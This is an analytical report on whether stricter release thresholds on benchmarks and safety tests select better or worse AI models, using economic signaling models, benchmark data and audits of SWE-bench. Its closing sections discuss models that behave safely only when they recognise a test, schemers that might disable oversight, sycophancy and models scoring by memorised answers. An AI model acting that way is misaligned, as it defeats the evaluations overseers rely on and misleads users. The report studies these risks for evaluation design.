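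Passing signals quality only if the signal is easier for better candidates to send, which is Spence's condition. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) uses a simple version in which effort e lowers the payoff of a candidate of quality θ by e/θ, and approval raises it by 1. If effort t guarantees a pass, only candidates of quality at least t will make that effort.

Suppose quality is evenly spread between 5 and 15. With a threshold of 8, candidates from 8 to 15 pass, and their average quality is 11.5. If the threshold rises to 11, those between 8 and 11 give up, and the average rises to 13. A stricter threshold always drives out the worst of the candidates who would otherwise have passed, even though the test measures only effort.

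### When passing is cheaper for the worse developer

Without Spence's condition, a stricter threshold can drive out the better candidates instead. Suppose two developers, X and Y, each have a model that scores 80 before any preparation, and release is worth 20 to each of them. X's model has a quality of 80, and X pays 2 for each extra point of score. Y's model has a quality of 50, and Y pays only 0.4 per point. Preparation changes the score but not the quality, and a developer that would just break even seeks release.

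| Threshold | Cost to X | Cost to Y | Passing | Average passing quality | Passing, costs swapped | Average, costs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | X and Y | 65 | X and Y | 65 |
| 90 | 20 | 4 | X and Y | 65 | X and Y | 65 |
| 95 | 30 | 6 | Y | 50 | X | 80 |

At a threshold of 95, getting X to pass would cost more than release is worth, so only Y passes. If X had the lower cost of passing, the same threshold would separate the two models correctly.

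Y might have the lower cost because it has many practice questions that resemble the test. X might refuse to use such questions, or might worry that practising for the test would damage untested skills. In the mixed pool of generalists and test-fitted models, the poor models already had higher scores. Here the two models start with the same score, and the reversal comes entirely from their developers' decisions.

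More generally, the highest threshold that a developer is willing to meet is

starting score + value of release / cost per extra point

This limit is 90 for X and 130 for Y, so Y would be willing to reach any score on a 100-point scale. As the threshold rises, developers with the lowest limits drop out first, so a stricter gate reliably improves the passing group if developers of better models have higher limits.

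A better model may have a higher limit even if its developer pays more per point, because it may start with a higher score. If X's model started at 86, its limit would be 96 and it would pass at 95. But the reversal would still occur at a higher threshold, since only Y would pass at 97.

The value of release matters too. A developer with a poor reputation may gain more from official approval than one customers already trust. The first would then be willing to meet a higher threshold, even if each extra point on the test took both developers the same effort.

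### Higher stakes and muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies candidates who differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. A candidate's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, such as the score a model would get without special preparation. Their gaming ability is how easily they can raise their action above that level. Observers see the action a candidate takes but can't tell how much of it comes from each source.

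Frankel and Kartik find that when people have stronger incentives to take higher actions, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action, meaning what they would do without those incentives. Incentives can grow because the stakes rise or because the signal becomes easier to manipulate.

We can see why by changing the two-developer example so that each model's starting score equals its quality. X then starts at 80 and Y at 50, with their original costs of 2 and 0.4 per point unchanged.

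| Value of release | Highest threshold X will meet | Highest threshold Y will meet | Passing at a threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.5 | 62.5 | X |
| 15 | 87.5 | 87.5 | X and Y |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | X and Y |

When release is worth 5, a threshold of 80 passes only X, the better model. When release is worth 20, no threshold passes X alone, and any threshold between 90 and 100 passes only Y. Each extra unit of value justifies enough preparation to add five times as many points to Y's score as to X's, so Y eventually overtakes X despite starting with a lower score.

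For a large pool, suppose that every extra point of score earns a developer a reward of w, and that raising the score by x points costs x²/(2g), where g is the developer's gaming ability. The best choice is then to raise the score by wg points, so

score = natural score + w × g

If natural score and gaming ability are independent and have the same standard deviation, the score has a correlation of 1/√(1 + w²) with natural score and w/√(1 + w²) with gaming ability.

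| Reward per point (w) | Correlation with natural score | Correlation with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

If quality is the natural score and both traits are normally distributed, muddled information alone doesn't cause a reversal. A stricter threshold still raises average quality as long as score and quality are positively correlated. For a reversal, better models must tend to have developers who are worse at gaming, with a correlation between quality and gaming ability below −1/w. No correlation can be that low when w is 1 or less, but when w is 4, anything below −0.25 is enough. High stakes therefore make a reversal easier to produce but don't guarantee one.

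This calculation assumes that every extra point is rewarded, as it might be on a public leaderboard, whereas a gate rewards only passing. The result in *Muddled Information* also concerns stakes and ease of manipulation, not strictness. A stricter gate could still raise the stakes if fewer models passed and approval became more valuable as a result.

Frankel and Kartik also show that actions can become less informative to those who already relied on them when more observers can see them. If customers and investors began to use a gate's scores, for example, developers would have more reason to inflate the scores, and the gatekeeper might learn less from them. The paper discusses similar problems in credit scoring, school testing and web search.

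### Relying less on the score

One response is to make decisions depend less on the score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can decide more accurately by committing in advance to underuse the data, because people then manipulate it less.

To illustrate the size of the gain with the pool of developers above, suppose a gatekeeper estimates quality by counting each point of score above the average as b points of quality, and developers care about this estimate, so w equals b. If b is 1, developers inflate their scores so much that the estimate is no more accurate than one that ignores the score.

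A gatekeeper that can't commit to a weight in advance will end up with a weight b of about 0.68, the best choice given how developers respond to it. The average squared error is then 32% of the variance in quality. Committing to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 29%. But developers inflate their scores less under that commitment, so once the scores are in, the gatekeeper will be tempted to use a weight of 0.74. If developers expect this, they will inflate their scores more from the start.

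### A more precise test can attract worse candidates

With a fixed pool of candidates, reducing a test's random error can lower the average quality of those who pass if the threshold is lenient. Si and Zhou find a different problem when candidates respond to the test. In their model, each candidate knows their own quality and chooses how much effort to make. The gatekeeper sees that effort with some random error and decides whether to approve the candidate. It wants to approve only candidates above a certain quality, and would reject everyone without evidence. The model assumes Spence's condition, which means that effort is easier for better candidates.

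In a simplified case in the paper, candidates either make an effort, which lowers their payoff by 8/θ, or make none. Approval again adds 1 to their payoff, so a candidate of quality θ makes the effort only if it raises their chance of passing by at least 8/θ. If effort raises that chance by 70 percentage points on a noisy test, only candidates with quality above 11.4 will try. If it raises the chance by 90 points on a more precise test, candidates above 8.9 will try. The gatekeeper wants only those above 11, so the more precise test attracts bad candidates, those between 8.9 and 11.

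Precision also has benefits, since fewer candidates pass by luck without trying and fewer who try fail by accident. When a test is already very precise, both kinds of accident are rare, so more precision adds little benefit. But each bad candidate who decides to try goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. Si and Zhou prove that the gatekeeper's payoff first rises with precision, then falls once precision is high. At high precision, the approval rate rises as the total payoff falls, so the average value of an approved candidate must fall too.

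This result depends on which equilibrium the candidates and gatekeeper reach. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In one equilibrium, nobody tries and the gatekeeper rejects everyone. The proof concerns another, in which all the good candidates and some of the bad ones try. Si and Zhou focus on this second equilibrium because no other is better for either side when precision is high.

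The outcome can be poor even with a nearly perfect test. In their main example, quality is evenly spread from 5 to 15, the gatekeeper breaks even at 11, and candidates can choose any amount of effort. As the noise disappears, the lowest quality that passes, x, solves

15 − x = 11 × ln(15/x)

This gives an x of about 7.8, so the average passing quality is 11.4, barely above the break-even level. If the gatekeeper could commit to requiring an effort of 11, only candidates with quality of at least 11 would pass. Their average quality would be 13, and the gatekeeper's total gain would be 2.8 times as large.

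The gatekeeper can't deter bad candidates just by announcing that threshold if it can later change its mind. Suppose candidates believe the announcement and the bad ones give up. A score just below the threshold then probably comes from a good candidate who was unlucky, so the gatekeeper will want to approve that candidate. Bad candidates who expect this start trying again.

If the gatekeeper can bind itself to a threshold, the best threshold is higher than the one it would otherwise use, and more precision always helps. The theory therefore supports a strict threshold that the gatekeeper never waives. A fixed number of places can have a similar effect, because candidates then have to beat each other and the gatekeeper has no reason to relax the standard.

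This problem depends on the decision being pass-or-fail. Si and Zhou give a contrasting example in which the benefit to candidates rises continuously with how good they look. A more precise test makes all of them try harder, but their scores still become more informative.

Their argument for a strict commitment also relies on Spence's condition. With X and Y's original costs, a gatekeeper that committed to a threshold of 95 would approve only the worse model.

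### Thresholds that make developers give up

Developers may also stop trying to meet a threshold but apply anyway, hoping for a lucky result. *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments* (Bertola, 2024) studies candidates who choose how well to perform, knowing that the assessor measures their performance imprecisely. Some aim above the threshold and fear failing through bad luck, while others aim below it and hope a measurement error will let them pass.

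Raising the threshold can improve the performance of a candidate who is aiming above it, until the effort is no longer worthwhile and performance drops suddenly. Suppose a candidate gains 1 from passing and loses 0.05x² from the effort of reaching performance x, and the measurement error is normal with an SD of 1. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3.2 increases the candidate's optimal performance from 2.8 to 3.6. At a threshold of 3.25, it falls to about 0.02.

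Bertola predicts that in a varied group, few candidates will perform close to the threshold, and finds this pattern in the results of a real exam that about half the candidates passed. The paper studies effort rather than hidden quality, so it doesn't show whether candidates who give up are better or worse than the rest. If those who give up are like developer X, who has a good model but finds preparation burdensome, their withdrawal lowers the average quality of those who pass.

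### Letting developers choose their own threshold

A developer that chooses a difficult test for itself may seem to send a strong signal. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) studies two firms that compete for one customer. Each firm commits to a test before it knows its product's quality. The customer sees how difficult each test was and whether each product passed, then picks the one more likely to be better.

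Each test shows without error whether quality is above or below its threshold, so passing a harder test always implies higher average quality. But a stricter threshold can still make it harder to choose between the products. If both firms take the same test and quality is evenly spread from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Threshold | Average quality if passed | Average quality if failed | Chance of picking the worse product |
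|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.9, both products fail 81% of the time, and the customer then has to choose between them at random. A threshold that maximizes the average quality of approved products can therefore be a poor one for a customer who must pick a product even when none passes.

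The customer does even better if the products take different tests. With thresholds of one third and two thirds, the chance of picking the worse product drops to 17%, because the customer can usually tell the products apart even when both pass or both fail.

If the firms choose their own tests, the only equilibrium is for each to choose its test's difficulty at random, with a threshold near the middle almost three times as likely as one near either end. The customer then picks the worse product about 23.1% of the time, slightly less often than if both firms used any single test. Banning thresholds above 0.79 lowers this only to about 23.0%. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that competition pushes firms towards tests that are a little too hard.

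In this model, a firm chooses its test before it knows its product's quality, so choosing a hard test reveals nothing about that quality. A developer that has already used its AI model would know more when choosing, and the gatekeeper could learn something from the choice. The guarantee that passing a harder test implies higher average quality also assumes that the test measures quality directly, so it doesn't extend to a gate that tests only some skills.

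### Evidence from teacher tests and website seals

*Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) examines American states' requirements that teachers pass a standardised test. A test sets a minimum for the skills it measures, but it also takes time and money, which may especially deter good applicants, for example because they have other job offers. Using a national survey of schools and their staff, the paper finds that testing requirements raised teachers' wages but produced no corresponding increase in their quality, as measured by educational background.

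The study compared teachers with and without a testing requirement, so it doesn't show that a higher pass mark would make the people who enter teaching worse. It does suggest that certification can make entry more expensive without improving who enters. Educational background is also an incomplete measure of how well someone teaches.

Website seals are a clearer case of bad candidates seeking certification. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of such seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Issuers did little to check whether sites deserved their seals, so dishonest sites could get one easily. These sites may also have had more to gain than honest ones from looking trustworthy.

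The main comparison was again between having a certificate and not having one, but Edelman also examined BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements. Its seal appeared to be a better, though still imperfect, guide to trustworthiness. This is weak evidence that stricter certification can help, because the schemes may have differed in other ways and Edelman didn't compare two thresholds on the same test.

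## Do real benchmarks show the conditions for a reversal?

To test directly whether a stricter release threshold lets worse models through, a study would need to vary the threshold and measure how well the models that pass perform in use. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such study, although older or unpublished ones may exist. The available evidence concerns the conditions for a reversal, such as how strongly different skills are correlated and whether top scores come from factors that don't help users, so it can't establish how often reversals happen.

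### Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others

The main argument against a reversal is that capability scores tend to rise together. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

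If deployed quality were as closely correlated with a gate's score as two typical benchmarks are with each other, and both were normally distributed, the deployed quality of models passing a threshold 1 SD above the mean would average about 1.1 SD above that of all candidates. Raising the threshold further would always increase that average.

Researchers have also used factor analysis and related methods to estimate how much of the variation in many test scores a few underlying abilities could explain. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmark scores across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% in another dataset. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90%, but for only five benchmarks and 19 models.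 In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component explains about half, the lowest of these figures.

These four estimates measure different quantities, because the share depends on the benchmarks and the method. Epoch AI used principal components, which capture noise in individual benchmarks as well as the ability the benchmarks share. It also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

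A common way to count factors is to keep only those larger than random data of the same size would produce. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds a single factor this way. The largest factor accounts for as much variance as 9.5 separate benchmarks, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 1.8. The next accounts for 0.9, below the chance level of 1.6. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* finds up to three factors larger than chance would explain.

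The second component in Epoch AI's data is borderline. Models that score high on it are better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, than their general capability would suggest, and worse at visual tasks and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic. If the pattern is real, then among models of similar general capability, those that are better at agentic tasks tend to be worse at mathematics, even though the two skills rise together across all the models.

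Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, though Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

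The distinction matters once developers respond to a release threshold. If the correlations are contingent, training a model to pass would not improve its other skills. The correlations are therefore evidence against a reversal caused by selection, but they provide little evidence about one caused by training.

### Close competitors agree less

Much of the agreement between benchmarks may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks include models released years apart, and that such models will rank in the same order on almost any test. A developer choosing what to release this month compares models that are much more alike.

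To see how much this could matter, suppose that general progress over time affects two skills equally and accounts for a share s of the variance in each. If c is the correlation between the skills among models released at the same time, the correlation across the whole pool is

s + (1 − s) × c

An overall correlation of 0.73 implies a correlation among contemporaries of 0.46 if s is 50%, but −0.35 if s is 80%. Under the weight condition for normal distributions, a correlation of −0.35 is negative enough for a reversal when the tested skill makes up 20% of deployed quality. The overall correlation alone doesn't show which case applies.

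*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows a similar inflation when a language model scores several candidate answers and a developer keeps the best. Adding candidates that were easy to tell apart raised the overall correlation between the scores and true quality from 0.47 to as high as 0.89, but the scores were no better at distinguishing similar candidates. With four candidates, a correlation of about 0.42 among answers to the same prompt was enough to get half of the possible benefit from choosing, and a correlation of about 0.76 was needed to get three-quarters.

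*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares AI models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten companies, the correlation is 0.72. On average, each extra point in coding goes with about half a point more in science, but individual models typically fall about 8 points above or below this trend.

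Some companies' models shifted from one side of the trend to the other. DeepSeek's V2.5 did 11.2 points better in science than its coding score predicted, while its later V3.2 did 4.7 points worse. The two scores still tended to rise together within each company, so the shift mostly means that one skill improved faster than the other. It doesn't show that progress in coding made models worse at science.

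The top of the coding table is more relevant to a strict gate. The five best coding models in Amin's data differ by up to 1.3 points in coding and 9.1 in science. The overall trend predicts that a 1.3-point lead in coding brings a lead of only 0.7 points in science, far less than the trend's typical error. A stricter coding threshold would therefore reject some of these models but do almost nothing to select for science ability, though it would not necessarily do harm.

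The data have weaknesses because developers reported most of the scores themselves and may have used different settings. Giving GPT-5.4 more computing time to answer moved it 7.8 points relative to the trend, about half as far as DeepSeek's models moved over several releases.

### A gate that tests one kind of work

We can test the whole argument on a small scale with the published results of *EverydayBench*. The benchmark reports the share of tasks that each of 19 AI agents completed satisfactorily in five kinds of everyday digital work. We can treat one kind as the gate's test and the other four as deployment, then raise the threshold until no agent passes.

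| Work that the gate tests | Tasks in the test | Other tasks passed, no gate | Other tasks passed, best threshold | Other tasks passed, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | 16 | 30.5% | 45.3% (8 agents) | 39.3% (1 agent) |
| Comparing options | 25 | 36.5% | 57.7% (2 agents) | 57.7% (2 agents) |
| Planning | 12 | 29.6% | 52.3% (1 agent) | 52.3% (1 agent) |
| Analysis | 11 | 32.9% | 52.5% (3 agents) | 52.5% (3 agents) |
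| Building deliverables | 13 | 29.9% | 45.3% (5 agents) | 43.0% (2 agents) |

For every kind of work, the strictest threshold that any agent can meet gives a better average than no gate. But for two of the five gates, a lower threshold gives an even better average. With a gate on looking things up, the average is highest when an agent must complete 7 of the 16 tasks. Raising the requirement to 8 excludes Claude Fable 5.1, the agent with the best record on the remaining 61 tasks. Raising it to 9 leaves only GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 24 of those 61, compared with Fable's 35.

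This happens even though success at looking things up correlates at 0.75 with success on the other tasks. With the gate on analysis, the average also dips slightly, from 47.5% to 46.7%, before rising again.

These falls could easily be due to chance. If an agent had an even chance on each of 16 tasks, its score would typically vary by about two tasks between sets, and Fable missed the threshold of 8 by one. The agents also aren't independent, since several use the same model with different software or reasoning effort. The trial is therefore better evidence that a strict threshold on a short test can stop helping than that the agents best at looking things up are worse at everything else. But a gatekeeper with only 16 tasks would also be unable to tell which of its rejections were due to chance.

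*EverydayBench* checks the effect of strictness by varying the score that a piece of work needs to count as complete. The usual cutoff is 85%. Moving it anywhere between 75% and 90% hardly changes the ranking of the agents, and the rank correlation with the original order stays at or above 0.94. At 95%, the correlation drops to 0.87.

The pass rates also track the agents' mean scores less closely as the cutoff rises, with the rank correlation falling from 0.92 at a cutoff of 75% to 0.75 at 95%. One likely reason is that the average agent completes only about 6 of the 77 tasks at 95%, so a single lucky or unlucky result can change its rank. Changing the minimum score for each part of a task had almost no effect on the ranking. Because these cutoffs apply to pieces of work rather than to the release of agents, the results can't show a reversal in the quality of released models.

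### Scores that a correct solver could not earn

A reversal becomes more plausible if the highest scores require something other than skill. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a software problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

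In most of these, the tests rejected correct work. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed. Another checked fixes for three separate faults when the description covered only one.

Suppose nobody could pass those 82 problems without knowing the hidden requirements, and the other 418 were sound. A perfect programmer would then score 83.6%. A very good model that had never seen the answers might solve 95% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones, for a score of 79.4%. A weaker model that had memorised some answers might solve 90% of the sound problems and half of the flawed ones, for a score of 83.4%.

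A threshold of 75% would pass both of these invented models, but one of 80% would pass only the weaker model. Above 83.6%, no model could pass on skill alone. The memorising model corresponds to the test-fitted models in the mixed pool.

OpenAI found signs that real models had memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the benchmark's best score had risen in the previous six months.

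OpenAI tested three other models from different companies for memorisation by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that leaked answers were widespread, but a reversal also requires weaker models to benefit more from them than stronger ones. If every candidate has memorised about the same amount, all the scores are too high, but their order may hardly change. Better models might even memorise more, which would help the gate pick them.

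Evidence from a wider set of benchmarks suggests the order is fairly robust. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability scale from 4,605 scores to measure how fast AI prices are falling. Ten older benchmarks link early models to recent ones. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for older and newer models, which would be expected if some questions had leaked into training data.

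Removing those six benchmarks changed the ranking less than the numbers behind it, as in the ImageNet experiment. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three statistical methods that Zhu tried, the part of the price fall attributed to rising capability roughly halved, because the remaining benchmarks implied smaller differences between models.

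However, that ranking covers a very wide range of models. In a list of 500, a rank correlation of 0.998 still allows a typical model to move about nine places. This would make little difference to a gate that passed half the list, but it could change most of the models that passed a gate for only the top 1%.

### Why the flaws give no exact ceiling

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and that software engineers found 249 in a separate review. The best model had scored 80.3% on the benchmark.

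An honest model could score more than 70% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, because some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete work can pass. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding those tasks leaves 170 or 180 with other faults, which would put an honest model's maximum score at about 77% or 75%.

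The best model still scored above either figure, so it must have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks that the reviewers considered broken in some other way. This doesn't prove that it had memorised the answers, because a task can be broken without being impossible. A skilled model might guess the name that a test expects from the conventions in nearby code, or solve a task despite a misleading prompt, which OpenAI also lists among the faults. However, the audit may have missed some faulty tasks, which would make the true ceiling lower.

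OpenAI earlier found far less memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The extra points could therefore come from memory, good guesses or reviewers' mistakes. Only memory would clearly make a high score a bad sign. Guessing well what a project's developers expect might be a useful skill in deployment.

A gatekeeper therefore can't use the flaw rate to calculate a safe maximum threshold. A better check would be to take the models that pass a very strict threshold and rescore them on only the sound tasks. If they do worse there than models just below the threshold, the threshold is selecting for something other than the intended skill.

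### Qualities that the tests leave out

Even a sound test can pass work that users wouldn't accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source software to review code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the automated tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

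The result shows that the test score overstates deployed quality, but a reversal would require the overstatement to grow quickly as scores rise. Suppose one model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would accept half of that work, so 30% of its attempts are acceptable. A second model that passes on 80% would be worse only if maintainers accepted less than 37.5% of its passing work. If they accepted half, as with the first model, the second would still be clearly better.

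Some of the gap may also arise because the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer could revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. Testing for a reversal would require comparing acceptance rates for models with different scores, ideally with the same maintainers and the same chance to revise.

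Other qualities don't enter the score at all, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The benchmark correlations are weak evidence about such a trait because they come mostly from tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, and a model could score near the top on all of these while still telling users what they want to hear.

The GPT-4o case shows partial coverage but not a reversal. When OpenAI withdrew the update, users went back to an earlier version. If that version had scored lower on the release tests, a threshold between the two scores would have passed only the update, which OpenAI later judged unfit. But OpenAI's accounts don't give scores and overall quality for a set of candidates, so we can't tell from them how a different threshold would have changed the average quality of the models that passed.

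### An agent that kept passing its own gate

One experiment did compare the score a gate uses with performance on fresh tasks. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) studies a shopping agent that repeatedly edits its own library of small skills. A language model proposes changes to settings such as how far down the search results to look. The gate tests the changed library on 20 shopping tasks and keeps it only if the average reward is strictly higher than before.

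Across six runs, the gate's measure rose by an average of 0.0064, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a separate set of 60 tasks, the agents' performance fell by 0.0486. Wang attributes the difference to selection. By chance, some edits suit the gate's 20 tasks better than shopping in general, and a gate that uses the same tasks every time keeps those edits.

Selection of this kind can explain why a gain disappears on fresh tasks. It can explain a loss only if many of the proposed edits are harmful, so that the ones that pass by luck do damage. That is plausible, since most random changes to a working system probably make it worse, but the experiment doesn't measure how many were harmful.

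The numbers are also too uncertain to be conclusive. Wang gives no confidence interval and argues that noise couldn't produce changes this large with opposite signs. But with an average reward of about 0.2, which is typical of several runs in the paper, the standard error of a 20-task average could be as high as 0.09. That is far larger than the reported gain, although pooling six runs reduces the noise.

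It is also unclear which six runs the figures describe. In the six runs that the paper lists edit by edit, accepted changes raised the gate's score by an average of about 0.04 each, more than six times the pooled figure. The result comes from one model in one simulated shop and is best read as a warning about reusing a small test.

It compares performance before and after the gate accepted changes, not under lenient and strict gates. A stricter gate might well have helped here, because requiring a larger improvement would have let fewer edits pass by luck.

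Wang did vary the gate's strictness in another experiment, which comes closest to the missing test. An edit had to beat the current score by a margin that ranged from 0 to 0.05, with three runs of ten rounds at each setting. The average number of accepted edits per run fell from 2.7 with no margin to 0.7 with the largest one. The paper doesn't report how the resulting agents did on fresh tasks, so we can't tell whether the stricter gates produced better agents.

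## Do stricter safety tests select models that only look safe?

When a gate tests behaviour, such as whether a model stays within its permissions, the untested trait may be how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests is then test-fitted, like one that has memorised the answers to a coding benchmark.

### Safe, openly unsafe, and safe only under test

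In an invented example, 1,000 candidate models each face 50 independent scenarios in which they could misbehave. Of these models, 600 are safe, 350 are openly unsafe and 50 are safe only under test. Safe models fail 4% of scenarios by accident, perhaps because they misread an instruction or the grader makes a mistake. Openly unsafe models fail 20%. Models that are safe only under test fail 0.5%, but in deployment they behave like the openly unsafe ones.

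By Bayes' rule, the share of passing models that are safe is

600s / (600s + 350u + 50d)

where s, u and d are the chances of passing for a model that is safe, openly unsafe, and safe only under test.

| Failures allowed | Safe models passing | Openly unsafe models passing | Models safe only under test passing | Share of passing models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 600 | 350 | 50 | 60% |
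| 10 | 600 | 204 | 50 | 70% |
| 6 | 598 | 36 | 50 | 87% |
| 4 | 571 | 6 | 50 | 91% |
| 2 | 406 | 0.4 | 50 | 89% |
| 1 | 240 | 0.1 | 49 | 83% |
| 0 | 78 | 0.0 | 39 | 67% |

Lowering the number of allowed failures from ten to four removes nearly all the openly unsafe models and few safe ones. Lowering it further mostly rejects safe models that failed by accident. The share of passing models that are safe only under test rises from 8% to 33%, even though slightly fewer of these models pass.

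The reversal depends on safe models failing more often than models that are safe only under test. If safe models failed 1% of scenarios, their share would peak at 92% and drop only to 90% at the strictest gate. If they failed 0.5%, there would be no reversal.

Whether a stricter gate helps also depends on how reliably a model recognises tests. Suppose a model that is safe only under test recognises 70% of the scenarios and fails 20% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 6.4%, compared with 4% for a safe model. A stricter gate therefore always helps, and 98% of the models that pass without a failure are safe. In this example, a model has to recognise more than about 82% of the scenarios before a strict gate favours it over a safe one.

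With five such models instead of 50, the safe share would peak at about 99% and fall to 95%.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris's *behavioural selection model* is one possible explanation of how AI models come to be safe only under test. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices. A pattern is more likely to survive if the actions it produces in training cause the training process to keep it. Applying the behavioural selection model therefore means identifying the patterns that do most to secure their own influence in deployment.

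Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three candidates:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected for its own sake, or want something closely linked to selection, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want influence in deployment because it would help them achieve some other long-term goal.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that worked well in training, such as flattering the user.

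All three would behave almost identically in training, because each would do whatever is most strongly selected. In deployment, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

A stricter threshold can't separate models that get the same score. Fitness-seekers and schemers have a reason to be especially careful during a test, so a stricter threshold might even favour them over safe models. But that inference goes beyond the behavioural selection model, and a safe model might be just as careful.

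The model doesn't estimate how common each pattern is. Mallen also warns that it leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection on its motives, which might matter more than selection.

### A simulation of alignment testing as selection

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens when developers repeatedly favour models that do well on an alignment test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with an alignment signal, which affects the test score, and a true value, which measures the belief's effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative.

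The simulation has no pass mark. A model's chance of being copied into the next generation is proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β means stronger selection on the test. In the simplest version, signal and value are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but have good signals, make up 25% of all beliefs when ρ is 0 and about 10% when it is 0.8. After selection with a ρ of 0, their average share was 35%, because selection removes beliefs with poor signals whether they are harmful or not. With a ρ of 1, no deceptive beliefs remained.

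Stronger selection on its own barely changed the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21% for every value of β that Eicher tried in this version. Without mutation, models could only inherit beliefs already in the population, so stronger selection mainly made the population settle faster.

A later version of the simulation allowed mutation and drew beliefs from three clusters, one of them deceptive. Raising β from 1 to 15 lowered average true value from −0.058 to −0.083, while test scores rose. This is the closest the simulation comes to a reversal, but the drop is small and could easily be due to chance. Each setting had 50 runs, and in a similar version true value typically varied by about 0.12 between runs.

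Improving the test had clearer effects. When evaluators gradually got better at distinguishing signal from true value, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points. Adding mutation and questions that adapted to common deceptive beliefs brought the total reduction to 8.7 points and raised true value. Adapting the questions without the other changes lowered true value.

The simulated beliefs don't respond to being tested, so "deceptive" here only means harmful but high-scoring. The simulation shows that selection on an imperfect alignment test can leave harmful traits in a population, but because its distributions are invented, we can't use it to estimate how often this happens to real models.

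### How often models recognise tests

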